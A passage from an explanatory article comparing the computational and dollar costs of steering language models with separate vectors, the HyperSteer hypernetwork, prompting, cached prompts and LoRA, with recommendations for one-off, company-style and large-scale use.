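Separate vectors and HyperSteer take the same amount of computation at just under 300 behaviours. For ten behaviours, separate vectors take less than half as much as HyperSteer. For 16,000, HyperSteer takes about an eighth as much as separate vectors. It can also produce vectors for descriptions outside its training set without further training, although those vectors score lower.

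The total for 16,000 behaviours is about 1.4 million trillion operations, which a processor sustaining 400 trillion a second would finish in an hour, for about $8. Generating the examples is likely to cost more. At 72 replies per behaviour, the full set has 1.15 million replies, which would cost about $500 at GLM 5.3's price if each were 100 tokens long.

The comparison leaves out the memory and computation HyperSteer needs to run. Its largest version for Gemma-2-2B is almost exactly as big as Gemma-2-2B itself, so a server needs enough memory for two models. The hypernetwork also has to process the description again for each new user prompt, but it doesn't run for every token of the reply, so it adds only about 7% to the computation for a 20-token description and a 300-token reply.

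A hypernetwork also doesn't reduce the computation needed for checking. Generating 50 test replies of 300 tokens each from a model with 2 billion weights takes about 60 trillion operations, nearly as many as HyperSteer's training takes for each behaviour. Testing 14 steering strengths this way takes 840 trillion, more than training a ReFT-r1 vector from scratch.

### The cheapest method for three kinds of use

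Prompting takes by far the least work when one user wants a one-off change. An instruction such as "Make this more formal" adds a few tokens to one request, and the user checks the result by reading it. Fine-tuning the model or searching for the right steering strength would take more work than it could save in a single conversation.

For a company's fixed style, a cached prompt is usually the cheapest place to start. LoRA becomes cheaper when the prompt is long, traffic is heavy and the company can host the trained model without renting extra processors. If the company already runs an open model and the style is a broad trait such as warmth, it can instead extract a steering vector from about a hundred examples. Once the company has found a safe strength for the vector, steering adds almost nothing to the cost of each reply.

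If cost is the only concern, prompting is also the best choice for a developer who needs thousands of behaviours on demand, because a new prompt needs no training. Caching helps less here, since many of the prompts will be used too rarely to stay in the cache. A hypernetwork is worth its cost when the developer needs the change to be internal, for example so that users can't override it with a message. Training a thousand separate LoRAs instead would cost $22,000 at the bank's $22 each, and they would fill ten shared deployments.
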